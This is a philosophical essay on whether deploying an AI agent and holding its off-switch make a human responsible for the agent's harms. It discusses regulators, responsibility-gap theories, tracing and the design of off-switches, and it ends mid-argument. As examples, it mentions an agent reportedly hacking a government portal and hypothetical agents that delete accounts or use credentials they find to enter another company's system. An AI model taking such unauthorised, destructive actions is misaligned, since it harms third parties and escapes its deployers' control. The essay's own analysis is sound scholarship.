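# Does the power to deploy and switch off make a human responsible for an AI agent?

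## The argument from deployment and the off-switch

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying goods, deleting files or running code, without a person approving each step. Businesses use agents to answer customers and process refunds, and individuals have begun to use them for correspondence and shopping. The person or organisation that puts an agent to work is its deployer, as distinct from the developer who built it. When an agent does harm, many regulators, lawyers and philosophers think the deployer is obviously responsible, because somebody chose to deploy the agent and somebody could have switched it off. The deployment argument is the claim that these two powers are together enough to make a human responsible for what an agent does.

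Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a blunt version of this argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would then ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called this the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents. The FTC had by then opened an investigation into OpenAI and others. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) reports more of his remarks. Asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal, Ferguson said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing" of these tools. He said audit trails show that agents which supposedly broke loose "were instructed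 to go do things and they did it", and that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

British regulators take much the same position. On 30 October 2026 the regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. Two of the four had already told businesses, each for its own field of law, that they remain responsible when they use AI agents. The competition regulator told businesses in CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an agent's conduct in the same way as for an employee's, even if another firm designed or supplies the agent. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes a director at the data protection regulator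 as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

Ferguson's hammer is an easier case than the one the British regulators have in mind. A man who types an order to hack a website, and gets that result, asked for the harmful act itself. Most people who use agents don't do that. In *Don't Blame the Bot*, Trent (2026) defends the deployer's responsibility as firmly as Ferguson does, and points out that programmers used to give software both a goal and a method, whereas people now give an agent the goal and often leave the method to it. An agent told to resolve a customer's complaint might delete the customer's account, though nobody told it to delete anything. If a human is responsible for the deletion, the instruction alone won't show it, so the case for responsibility must rest on the human's power to start and stop the agent.

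### The premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone chose to deploy the agent.
2. That person could have declined.
3. Someone could have stopped the agent while it ran.
4. Whoever can start and stop a thing controls it.
5. Whoever controls a thing is responsible for what it does.

Therefore a human is responsible for what the agent does.

In a company, the power to deploy an agent and the power to switch it off may belong to different people. A head of operations may decide to deploy it, while a supervisor on the night shift holds the switch. Neither can do both, so neither fits the description "whoever can start and stop a thing". The company as a whole fits it, which is usually enough for a fine or a damages claim but less useful for deciding whether the supervisor did wrong.

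The power to start and stop something also gives only coarse control over it. A person who lights a bonfire and stands beside it with a hose controls whether it burns, but not where the wind carries the sparks. If a spark sets fire to the neighbour's shed, most people would still rightly hold that person responsible, but they would do so because bonfires are known to throw sparks and the shed was close, and neither fact is in the five premises.

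The conclusion can also be read in two ways. On the weak reading, whenever an agent does harm, some human is responsible for *something*, such as deploying it untested or ignoring an alert. On the strong reading, the deployer is responsible for *each harmful act*. People move from one reading to the other without noticing. Trent writes that when a deployed system acts, "a human created the conditions that made that action possible". This is true, but it supports only the weak claim, because the engineers who trained the model also created some of those conditions. The CMA makes the strong claim when it compares an agent to an employee, but its claim is about law.

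Some people accept the weak claim but reject the strong one. The think tank interface argues in a policy brief that once agents become autonomous enough to significantly limit the user's control, responsibility should shift to developers and others upstream, who are best placed to prevent harm. Its model is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, under which liability moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The law firm Ashurst describes a "many hands" problem, in which accountability is split among the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it and the deployer, and it becomes harder to say whose error it was as agents interact and errors cascade. Both arguments are about which human is responsible. Some philosophers doubt even the weak claim. They think there can be a responsibility gap,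 a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions.

### Responsible in what sense?

"Responsible" has at least four meanings here, and the argument is much better for some of them than for others.

Blameworthiness is deserving moral blame for an outcome. Answerability is owing other people an explanation and a justification of what happened. People are often answerable without being blameworthy. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies after a faultless operation owes the family an account but deserves no blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it may or may not require fault. A forward-looking duty is an obligation to prevent future harm, which for AI agents means testing, limiting and watching them.

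Officials and commentators switch freely among these senses of responsibility. Ferguson says the man with the hammer should suffer consequences, which combines liability with a good deal of blame. Trent's complaint that an agent cannot sit in front of a regulator and explain itself is about answerability. The CMA's guidance contains a flat statement of liability, backed by fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but most of it covers the forward-looking duty to test the agent before deployment, have someone with appropriate experience review its work regularly, and fix the prompts or workflows quickly when it goes wrong.

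The inference from control to responsibility is safest when the responsibility is a duty to prevent harm. A person who can decide whether an agent runs, and can halt it, is well placed to prevent harm, so it is reasonable to ask them to try. This duty applies before anything has gone wrong and doesn't require anyone to predict the particular act.

Answerability follows nearly as easily. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical paper on how people can supervise agents, defends "strict moral answerability". On this view, the person for whom an agent acts must answer for what it does, whether or not that person was at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This is close to the strong claim, and it seems right, but it requires only that the person give an explanation. A deployer can give a full and honest account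 of a disaster, and the account may show that the deployer did nothing wrong.

Liability depends on what a legislature or a court has decided. A law can make a deployer pay for every harmful act without proof of control, and some rules of civil liability come close to that. Other laws apply only to someone with a particular state of mind. Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by the law professor Paul Ohm, who agrees that agents' actions are not independent of their creators but thinks hacking law is poorly equipped to deal with those actions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. If a deployer asked for something else and the agent broke into a computer along the way, the deployer may not have intended any access.

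Blameworthiness is the hard one.

### Control, knowledge and the drunk driver

Philosophers since Aristotle have set two conditions on blame. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. However bad the result, a driver whose brakes fail without warning does not deserve blame, because the control condition is not met. The same is true of a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a bottle that the factory mislabelled, because the knowledge condition is not met.

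Apply the two conditions at the moment an agent does harm, and the deployer will often fail both. The deployer may be asleep, or in a meeting, or watching a screen on which the harmful act looks like a thousand harmless ones. But the same is true of a drunk driver. At the moment of the crash he can't steer properly and may not know there is a cyclist in front of him, and nobody thinks that this excuses him. He had control earlier, when he chose to drink with the car keys in his pocket, and he knew then what drunk drivers do. Philosophers call this move tracing: grounding responsibility for a later event, over which a person had no control, in an earlier choice over which the person did. (Baum and colleagues use the word differently, for a requirement that some human in the chain of design or operation understands the system and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.)

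When the off-switch is too slow to prevent a harm, the deployment argument relies mainly on tracing, which bases blame for the harm on the earlier choice to deploy. But an earlier choice isn't always enough for blame. A driver who has his first epileptic seizure at the wheel chose to drive and could have stayed at home, but he had no reason to expect a seizure. Similarly, the choice to deploy an agent makes the deployer blameworthy for a later harm only if, at the time, the deployer could have chosen otherwise and had reason to expect such a harm.

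One condition for blame is that the type of harm was foreseeable. The type should be described specifically enough to suggest a precaution. For example, an agent with permission to delete accounts may delete the wrong one, so the deployer can remove the permission or keep a backup. A broader description, such as "something might go wrong", fits every machine and would make every deployer to blame for everything. A description that named the account and the day would make nobody to blame, because nobody could foresee that much detail. Public warnings make more types of harm foreseeable. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* summarises advice from six cybersecurity agencies to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access to sensitive data. A firm that ignores this advice, and whose agent then leaks the data, will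 have difficulty arguing that the leak was unforeseeable.

The other requirement is a real alternative. An employee who would lose the job by refusing to run the company's agent has only a weak one, and a customer whose software supplier turns an agent on overnight has none until he finds out. Most companies do have a real alternative, and it is usually much less drastic than refusing to deploy, such as deploying the same agent with a spending limit or without the power to delete. So a deployer may often deserve blame for how it deployed the agent, which the premise "that person could have declined" omits.

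### What an off-switch has to be

If nobody uses the switch, whoever held it is responsible, if at all, for an omission. Not every omission makes someone responsible, since everyone is failing to do countless things at any moment. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is responsible for the death in a way that a sunbather who can't swim is not. The lifeguard had a duty to act, could see he was drowning, and could have saved him. If the swimmer was beyond rescue before anyone could have reached him, the lifeguard may still deserve blame for not trying, but her failure did not cause the death.

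How often a supervisor has any such chance depends on the arrangement. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes each action and a person approves it before it happens. A human on the loop watches the agent act and can intervene, but doesn't approve each action. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts and nobody is watching at the time. Usage varies. The CMA asks for a "human in the loop" to check that the agent is making correct decisions, but then describes regular review. The deployment argument is mostly about humans on the loop. It matters least when a human is in the loop, because that person approved the act itself.

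Baum and colleagues doubt that vigilance alone can make being on the loop work for agents. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews every message, she may as well write them herself. If she looks only at overall patterns, she will miss harms that build up over many small actions and become visible only afterwards. People's attention also drifts, and they get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues conclude that much of the human's control has to come before the agent acts, through rules, limits and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Some writers call this being *over* the loop. It fits with tracing, since it moves the important choice back to a time when a person could make it properly.

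An off-switch supports responsibility for a failure to use it only if it is an effective one, and that comes to five tests:

- **It works.** Pressing it stops the agent, along with any copies and any tasks the agent has already set running elsewhere.
- **Its holder has authority.** A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to halt the system holds half a switch.
- **Its holder has a reason to act.** Something that the holder saw, or should have seen, indicates that the agent is doing harm.
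- **There is enough time.** The holder can notice, decide and act before the harm is done.
- **Stopping looks safe.** The holder has grounds to think that a halt will not make things worse, as it might if the agent has moved half of a database, or has bought shares that it was about to sell.

These tests, along with foreseeability and a real alternative at deployment, are the ones to apply to an actual case. People most often skip the question of whether the supervisor had time to act, perhaps because "someone could have switched it off" sounds complete without it. When a single irreversible act does all the harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file, a supervisor on the loop has no time to intervene unless there is some warning.

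### Fifty wrong orders

Suppose an agent that trades or buys stock for a company starts sending 5 wrong orders a second. A supervisor is watching the screen, with a working switch and the authority to use it. She takes 3 seconds to notice, 5 to decide and 2 to act. In those 10 seconds, the agent sends 50 wrong orders.

The supervisor is not to blame for all 50 orders. Even if she had pressed the switch the instant she noticed, the agent would have run for 5 seconds and sent 25, so no one in her position could have prevented those. A competent supervisor would also need time to decide whether the orders were really wrong and whether a halt would leave the company stuck with half-finished deals. If 2 seconds is a reasonable time for that decision, a competent supervisor would have stopped the agent after 7 seconds and 35 orders, and this one is to blame for at most the last 15.

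Suppose the deployer could also have installed, with little effort or expense, an automatic limit that halts the agent after 10 orders until a person confirms that it should go on.

| Orders | Could the supervisor have prevented them? | Could the deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | No | Only by approving every order in advance, or by not deploying |
| 11–25 | No | Yes, with the automatic limit |
| 26–35 | Only by pressing the switch without thinking | Yes, with the automatic limit |
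| 36–50 | Yes, by deciding in 2 seconds | Yes, with the automatic limit |

The deployer and the supervisor could each have prevented the last 15, and both may deserve blame for them. The supervisor's slowness doesn't reduce the deployer's blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

Whether the deployer deserves blame for orders 11 to 50 depends on what it could foresee. It knew, or could have found out, how fast the agent sends orders and roughly how fast a person reacts, so it could have calculated how many orders would go out before anyone stopped the agent. If wrong orders were a known type of failure, the deployer in effect chose to accept about 50 of them each time, when it could have limited them to 10. It could not reasonably have prevented the first 10 by having a person approve each order, because that person would have only a fifth of a second per decision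 or would slow the agent until it was no longer useful. If the agent's work was worth that much risk, the deployer did nothing wrong in running it, though it still owes the people affected by those 10 orders an explanation and perhaps a refund.

If the other facts stay the same but the failure is of a type that nobody could reasonably have predicted or would have thought to set a limit against, the supervisor is still open to blame for the last 15 orders. The deployer must still answer for all 50, and the law may make it pay for them. But it is hard to find anybody who deserves blame for the first 35, although someone chose to deploy the agent, could have declined, and had a supervisor sitting next to a working switch.

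## The imagined war robot and the dispute over a responsibility gap

Philosophers were arguing about harms like those first 35 orders long before AI agents were on sale. The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn, such as lifts, robot pets and planetary rovers. Three years later Robert Sparrow imagined a weapon that kills surrendering soldiers on purpose, and much of the later debate is about his case. The dispute is mainly over blameworthiness, though some of the best replies are about answerability.

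### Machines without a manual

Matthias starts from the control condition. He thinks the operating manual determines who meets it for an ordinary machine. The manual lists what the machine will do in response to what its operator does, so it transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. For simple things, common knowledge serves as the manual. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

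The operator stops being responsible when the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, or when he can no longer steer it. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth driving a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. In a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and nobody is responsible. Matthias then imagines that the vehicle can learn. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its own route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle decided from experience it had gathered on Mars.

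A machine like this has no complete manual, because it changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias emphasizes reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, so its maker has to permit errors. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Supervision doesn't help if the machine has better information than the supervisor, or if it handles too many variables too quickly for a person to follow. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. He also thinks society can't realistically give up these machines.

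Matthias rejects the deployment argument's fourth premise, that whoever can start and stop a thing controls it. He is right that the premise is too simple, but he makes too much of the fact that nobody can predict the particular act. In a footnote he considers a manufacturer who knows that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and he dismisses this knowledge as useless for deciding responsibility because it doesn't rule out errors. Yet people are often blamed on statistical grounds. A drunk driver, for example, knows only that he is more likely than a sober one to hit somebody. In another footnote Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is close to the main one for anyone deciding whether to deploy an AI agent.

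### Sparrow's weapon

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) presents a hypothetical case in which an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion about orders. The aircraft knew the situation and had reasons for what it did. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it meant to frighten the soldiers looking on. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it.

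The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. More importantly, Sparrow thinks, an autonomous system is one that can do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those things would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

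Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow agrees that this would be fair for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he says a weapon that chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible, and at some point it stops being fair.

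The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To hold someone responsible is to think that punishment could be appropriate, and punishment involves suffering. The machine would have to suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy, so that if it turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this standard. One that did would be a moral person and would count as one of our soldiers, so there would be no point in sending it to war to spare them.

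Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible for what they do. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people when nobody can be responsible, he argues, is to "treat our enemy like vermin", while blaming an officer would mean punishing him for something he didn't control. Sparrow concludes that using the weapon is wrong.

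He accepts that having a person approve each attack would work for a while. But battles get faster, an enemy can jam the radio link, and a weapon that waits for approval loses to one that doesn't. All these pressures also make an off-switch less effective.

The step that excuses the commander matters for deployers, and it is the weakest. It depends on Sparrow's principle that when an agent acts from its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. This isn't true even of human beings, since the law of command responsibility punishes superiors who fail to stop crimes that their soldiers freely choose to commit. The case of child soldiers also counts against him. If a commander gives a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village, most people would blame the commander *more* for the deaths because the boy was too young to know better. Sparrow has shown that the killings are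 not the commander's own acts, but the commander can still be to blame for them.

Sparrow's description also leaves out what the commander knew. If the aircraft had twice fired on actors carrying white flags in trials, and the commander had read the report, he is to blame for the deaths, however autonomous the aircraft is. Suppose instead that it had flown a thousand missions, had spared surrendering troops more reliably than human pilots do, and had shown no sign of this behaviour in any test a careful person would have thought to run. Then it is hard to blame him, and if there is a responsibility gap, it would be in a case like this. An off-switch would change that only if someone saw the attack coming and could still use it in time.

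### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), denies that the commander lacked control. In his version of the case, the commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. He thinks that the argument also covers a drone that kills them knowingly. It goes roughly like this:

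1. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. This must hold in all relevantly similar situations.
2. A commander controls, in this sense, whether a drone goes out and some targets might be bombed.
3. Control over this general outcome is enough to meet the control condition.

Therefore the commander can't escape responsibility by pointing to a lack of control.

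The commander does not control whether *these* soldiers are bombed, because in similar situations the drone might have attacked someone else or nobody. Himmelreich thinks this matters less than it seems to. He imagines a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. In another example, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. She may have done nothing wrong, but she can be called on to explain why she took the risk.

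The second premise is true but weaker than it appears. Himmelreich describes the general outcome as one in which the drone is deployed and "some target is bombed or no target is bombed". That covers everything that could happen once the drone is deployed, so controlling the general outcome just means controlling whether the drone is deployed. The premise therefore only restates the first two premises of the deployment argument, that someone chose to deploy the system and could have declined.

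The random killer is also a misleading comparison. He controls whether there is a death, because somebody dies whichever way his machine works. But when a shop uses an agent to process refunds, nearly every possible outcome is harmless. The rescue is a much better comparison, and it supports answerability.

Himmelreich more or less accepts this. He says that the commander is responsible for taking a risk but not for the particular bombing. He leaves open when she is also blameworthy, and how improbable a harm can be and still count as part of the risk she took. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which works on practical ethics, suggests that even deciding to risk a bad outcome may not be enough for genuine moral responsibility, if the decision was justified and was neither negligent nor reckless. That seems right about blame but wrong about answerability, since the rescue leader still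 has to explain the decision to the ranger's family.

In Himmelreich's main example, the commander has no contact with the drone after it leaves. His argument doesn't depend on an off-switch, so it supports only the part of the deployment argument that concerns the decision to deploy.

### Would a gap matter?

Peter Königs is willing to believe in responsibility gaps but doubts that they are worth worrying about. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) begins with an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't predict or control what it did, but she is plainly to blame. So a gap can exist only where nobody was careless and nobody meant harm. Königs challenges believers in gaps to describe such a case and to explain why the machine's autonomy is what excuses the people involved.

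The second version of Sparrow's story is a plausible example of a responsibility gap. A common worry about such gaps is that people will stop taking care if nobody can be blamed. Königs answers that society needs blame, compensation and punishment to discourage carelessness and malice, and that a gap exists only where there was neither. It follows that a gap removes no deterrent that society needs.

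The logic is fine, but it is hard to tell who was careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this problem in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) against Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, two philosophers with a similar view who compare AI to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. But the dispute is over whether anyone can set reasonable standards of care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. In the early years of a technology, a careless deployer can often pass for an unlucky one. This is a reason to write the standards quickly, but it doesn't show that careful deployers are to blame.

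Königs also disputes Sparrow's claim about just war. The usual rules are to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm proportionate, and use the least harmful means available. An army can follow or break all of these rules whether or not anyone is responsible for what its weapons do. Königs says respect can be shown in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence. This reply is too quick, because Sparrow thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened, and a monument won't tell them. But a commander can owe them an answer without being to blame.

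Lawyers have a version of the same dispute. Kevin Jon Heller holds that autonomous weapons raise a concern about accountability only if they leave larger gaps than human soldiers already do, since a soldier who kills a civilian by honest mistake generally commits no crime. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that the existing gap isn't inevitable and that the two gaps can't be cleanly compared. Heller's test may be reasonable for deciding whether to permit a weapon, but it doesn't help determine who is responsible after the weapon has killed someone.

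In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Marc Champagne argues that Königs's position is incoherent because a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is bad by definition. Königs had already addressed this in a footnote. If the term means that someone *ought* to be responsible and nobody is, he would say that there are no such gaps, so Champagne's argument settles little beyond what the term means.

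He also argues that no one can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine does, so it makes no sense to call its makers negligent for failing to. He rejects a comparison with a soldier who shoots an arrow after taking all reasonable precautions. He thinks a better one is the cartoon revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that may choose their own direction. This comparison raises the question of whether we would give such guns to the police.

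A police chief presumably would not hand out bullets that make their own decisions. If he did, and one flew into a crowd, he would be to blame because he knew the bullets made their own decisions. A deployer can know that a machine is unpredictable and act on that knowledge. The unpredictability excuses him only if he also had good reason to think that whatever the machine chose would be acceptable.

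### Too many people, or one volunteer

Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper by Baum and colleagues, thinks that talk of a gap gets things backwards. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that when AI does harm there are too many responsible people. By "responsible" he means answerable:

1. A person must answer for a harm if she caused it, or helped to cause it, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.
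2. Many of the people who develop and use an AI system help to cause the harm it does.
3. They all had an obligation to guard against such harm.

Therefore many people must answer for it.

Kiener supports the first premise with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, people would rightly be appalled. The child's parents are entitled to hear from him what happened, and that he had been driving with care. Kiener says that the premise best explains what we think the driver should do next, but that this is not a conclusive argument for it.

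Kiener then turns to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when its sensors detect that the road is clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks both Carol and Dan must answer for the whole crash. If testers, regulators, designers and executives are also involved, there is a practical dilemma, because nobody can call all of them to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

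The first premise is plausible, and it applies to deployers regardless of how much they control. It explains why a company should answer even for the ten wrong orders that it could not reasonably have prevented. The dilemma is less troubling than Kiener suggests. It isn't arbitrary to go to the deployer first, because the deployer chose the agent's task and permissions, benefited from its work, and is often the only party the victim has dealt with. Kiener allows that it may be appropriate to start with those who bear more responsibility.

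Kiener's view is less helpful about the off-switch. A supervisor who sat and watched did not obviously cause anything, and Kiener leaves aside how responsibility for omissions works. He also suggests that once everyone has answered properly, nobody needs to be blamed unless the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. If he is right, many supposed responsibility gaps are accidents that someone still has to explain.

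People could agree in advance who should do the explaining. Champagne and Tonkens propose roughly this in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015). They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do in exchange for the prestige of the office. The argument rests on the assumption that a person can become responsible for something by agreeing to be, even if nothing else connects her to it.

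That is true of some kinds of responsibility. A general can promise to pay, explain or resign, but she can't make herself deserve blame. If a girl breaks a window and her father says "blame me", he can pay the glazier, but saying so doesn't make him deserve reproach if he did nothing wrong. The blank check can therefore make the general liable and answerable but not blameworthy, and blameworthiness is what Sparrow was worried about.

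The signature also has to be free and informed. A general can turn down the post, but someone who clicks through the terms of a shopping agent has hardly accepted a comparable burden in return for prestige. When someone really does volunteer, the idea is useful because it picks out one person from Kiener's crowd, and she can't complain that the choice was arbitrary. Kiener makes a similar point about people who take responsibility after the event.

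### Four gaps, and what control is for

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the term "responsibility gap" conflates at least four problems, and they complain that most writers notice only one. They also point out that some of these problems are older than learning machines, since large bureaucracies have always produced harms for which no individual is to blame. Their list is useful for testing the deployment argument, because the power to start and stop a system affects each problem differently.

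| Gap | Example | Does the power to deploy and stop close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves blame | A road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | No |
| Moral accountability: people can't explain their own decisions to others | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis reached with AI | No, though the doctor can explain why she relied on the system |
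| Public accountability: public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens | Contractors who can't or won't say why software for US welfare benefits failed | Only if the public body refuses to deploy software that it can't explain |
| Active responsibility: people don't see their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it | Soldiers with a new AI weapon and too little training | No. It gives them the duty without the training |

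The gap in moral accountability makes it harder to infer that whoever deploys an agent is answerable for it, because a deployer may owe an explanation and be unable to give one. Kiener would reply that an answer need not be sophisticated, and that "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough. That might be enough from the lorry driver, but if a bank's agent refused a thousand people a loan, most of them would expect the bank to tell them why. The bank should have considered that before it chose an agent whose decisions it couldn't explain.

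The gap in active responsibility deserves more attention. Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that the discussion of AI concentrates on who authored an act and, to some extent, on who must justify it, rather than on duties of care.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend addressing all four gaps by designing systems for meaningful human control. The theory behind this, which Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018, has two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The *tracing* condition, which Baum and colleagues also use, requires that someone in the chain of design and use understand the system and know that others may justly hold her responsible for its effects.

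Sparrow's weapon fails the tracking condition because it bombs soldiers even though it has detected their surrender, which is a decisive reason not to bomb them. Giving an officer an off-switch would not fix this unless he caught each such decision in time. A simple system that reliably does what its users have good reason to want could meet both conditions with nobody watching. So on this theory an off-switch is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Himmelreich notes that the theory requires a lot of the machine, which must respond to moral reasons, whereas his own account requires a lot of the commander, whose order must make the difference across a range of situations.

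Meaningful human control is a better guide to building systems than to assigning blame. If a system turns out not to track the right reasons, it follows from the theory that control was missing, but not that anyone should have noticed. An employer could also nominally meet the tracing condition by naming an employee who had little control over the system. That employee would then take the blame for it, as what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

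Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp draw a more radical conclusion from the same concern with control. They argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, nobody is to blame for some of the harms machines cause, and designers, manufacturers, regulators and others are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think we should worry instead about a *control gap*, where a machine falls short of the control it ought to have and so poses more risk than is morally acceptable. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

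This seems mostly right, and it means a deployer can ask the important question, whether an agent's risks are acceptable, while somebody can still do something about them. But knowing that a risk was unacceptable isn't enough to establish who is to blame. The deployer may have relied on a developer's honest and careful tests that missed the fault. Whether anyone is then to blame depends on what they could have foreseen.

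### Foresight at the earlier choice

Like the case of the drunk driver, the deployment argument relies on tracing, where blame for a later event rests on an earlier choice. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas argues that tracing often fails because the person couldn't have foreseen the later event when making the choice. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who is rude and callous when he lays off employees. Jeff can't help it any more, because being a jerk is now second nature to him. He deliberately became one at fifteen, because the jerks at his school were popular. Most people want to blame him for how he treats the employees, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen that his new manner would lead him to humiliate employees he was laying off.

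Like young Jeff, deployers often make a choice whose later results are hard to foresee. Suppose someone sets up an agent in March to answer supplier emails. In June the agent finds a login in an old message, uses it to enter a supplier's system and deletes data there. It is unclear how much of this the deployer should have foreseen in March.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied to Vargas that Jeff needed only to be able to foresee that a jerk would treat people badly, not to foresee the layoffs. Himmelreich similarly says the commander is bound to know that mistakes might happen. The reply works for Jeff because being a jerk consists of treating people badly, but Himmelreich's version is too broad to suggest any precaution. For the email agent, the right description of the failure is that agents use whatever credentials they find. If that was a known type of failure in March,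 the deployer should have kept passwords out of the agent's reach and is to blame for not doing so. If nobody had reason to suspect it, Vargas's objection stands.

Himmelreich has a better point when he says that the standard of foresight rises with the stakes. An officer sending out an armed drone must look much harder for possible failures than someone using an agent to book restaurants. But even a careful search can miss a failure. A deployer who skipped the tests is to blame for a harm if reasonable tests would probably have revealed the danger. If they would not have, he was still careless, but his carelessness made no difference to this harm.

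Tracing also requires the earlier choice to have been at fault in some way, and the choice to deploy may have been right. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that a commander does not stay innocent by refusing to use AI. If he picks a slower or less discriminating human process when a better and tightly constrained AI option is available, he accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of his own "moral safety". Suppose that, for this reason, a commander ought to deploy an AI weapon in some battle. He does, and it kills someone whom no reasonable precaution would have saved. It would be strange to blame him for the death on the grounds that he could have declined, when declining would have been wrong.

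But Jeff, in Vargas's example, formed his character once, at school, whereas the deployer of an agent that runs for months can choose every morning whether to switch it off. If the deployer leaves the agent running as before after the first odd login in April, or after a news report about the same failure at another company, that is a new decision made with better information. An off-switch that is far too slow to stop any single harmful act can therefore still matter a great deal to blame, because it lets the deployer reconsider, and by June the deployer may be able to foresee harms that were unforeseeable in March.

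### Standing by

The other objection is to the idea that someone is responsible for an act because he could have stepped in. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a much-discussed example in which Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and is able to make him do it. Black waits to see what Jones decides, and will intervene only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black doesn't intervene. Frankfurt used the example to show that Jones can be responsible although he couldn't have done otherwise. The example also shows that the act is still Jones's even though Black was watching the whole time and had power over what happened.

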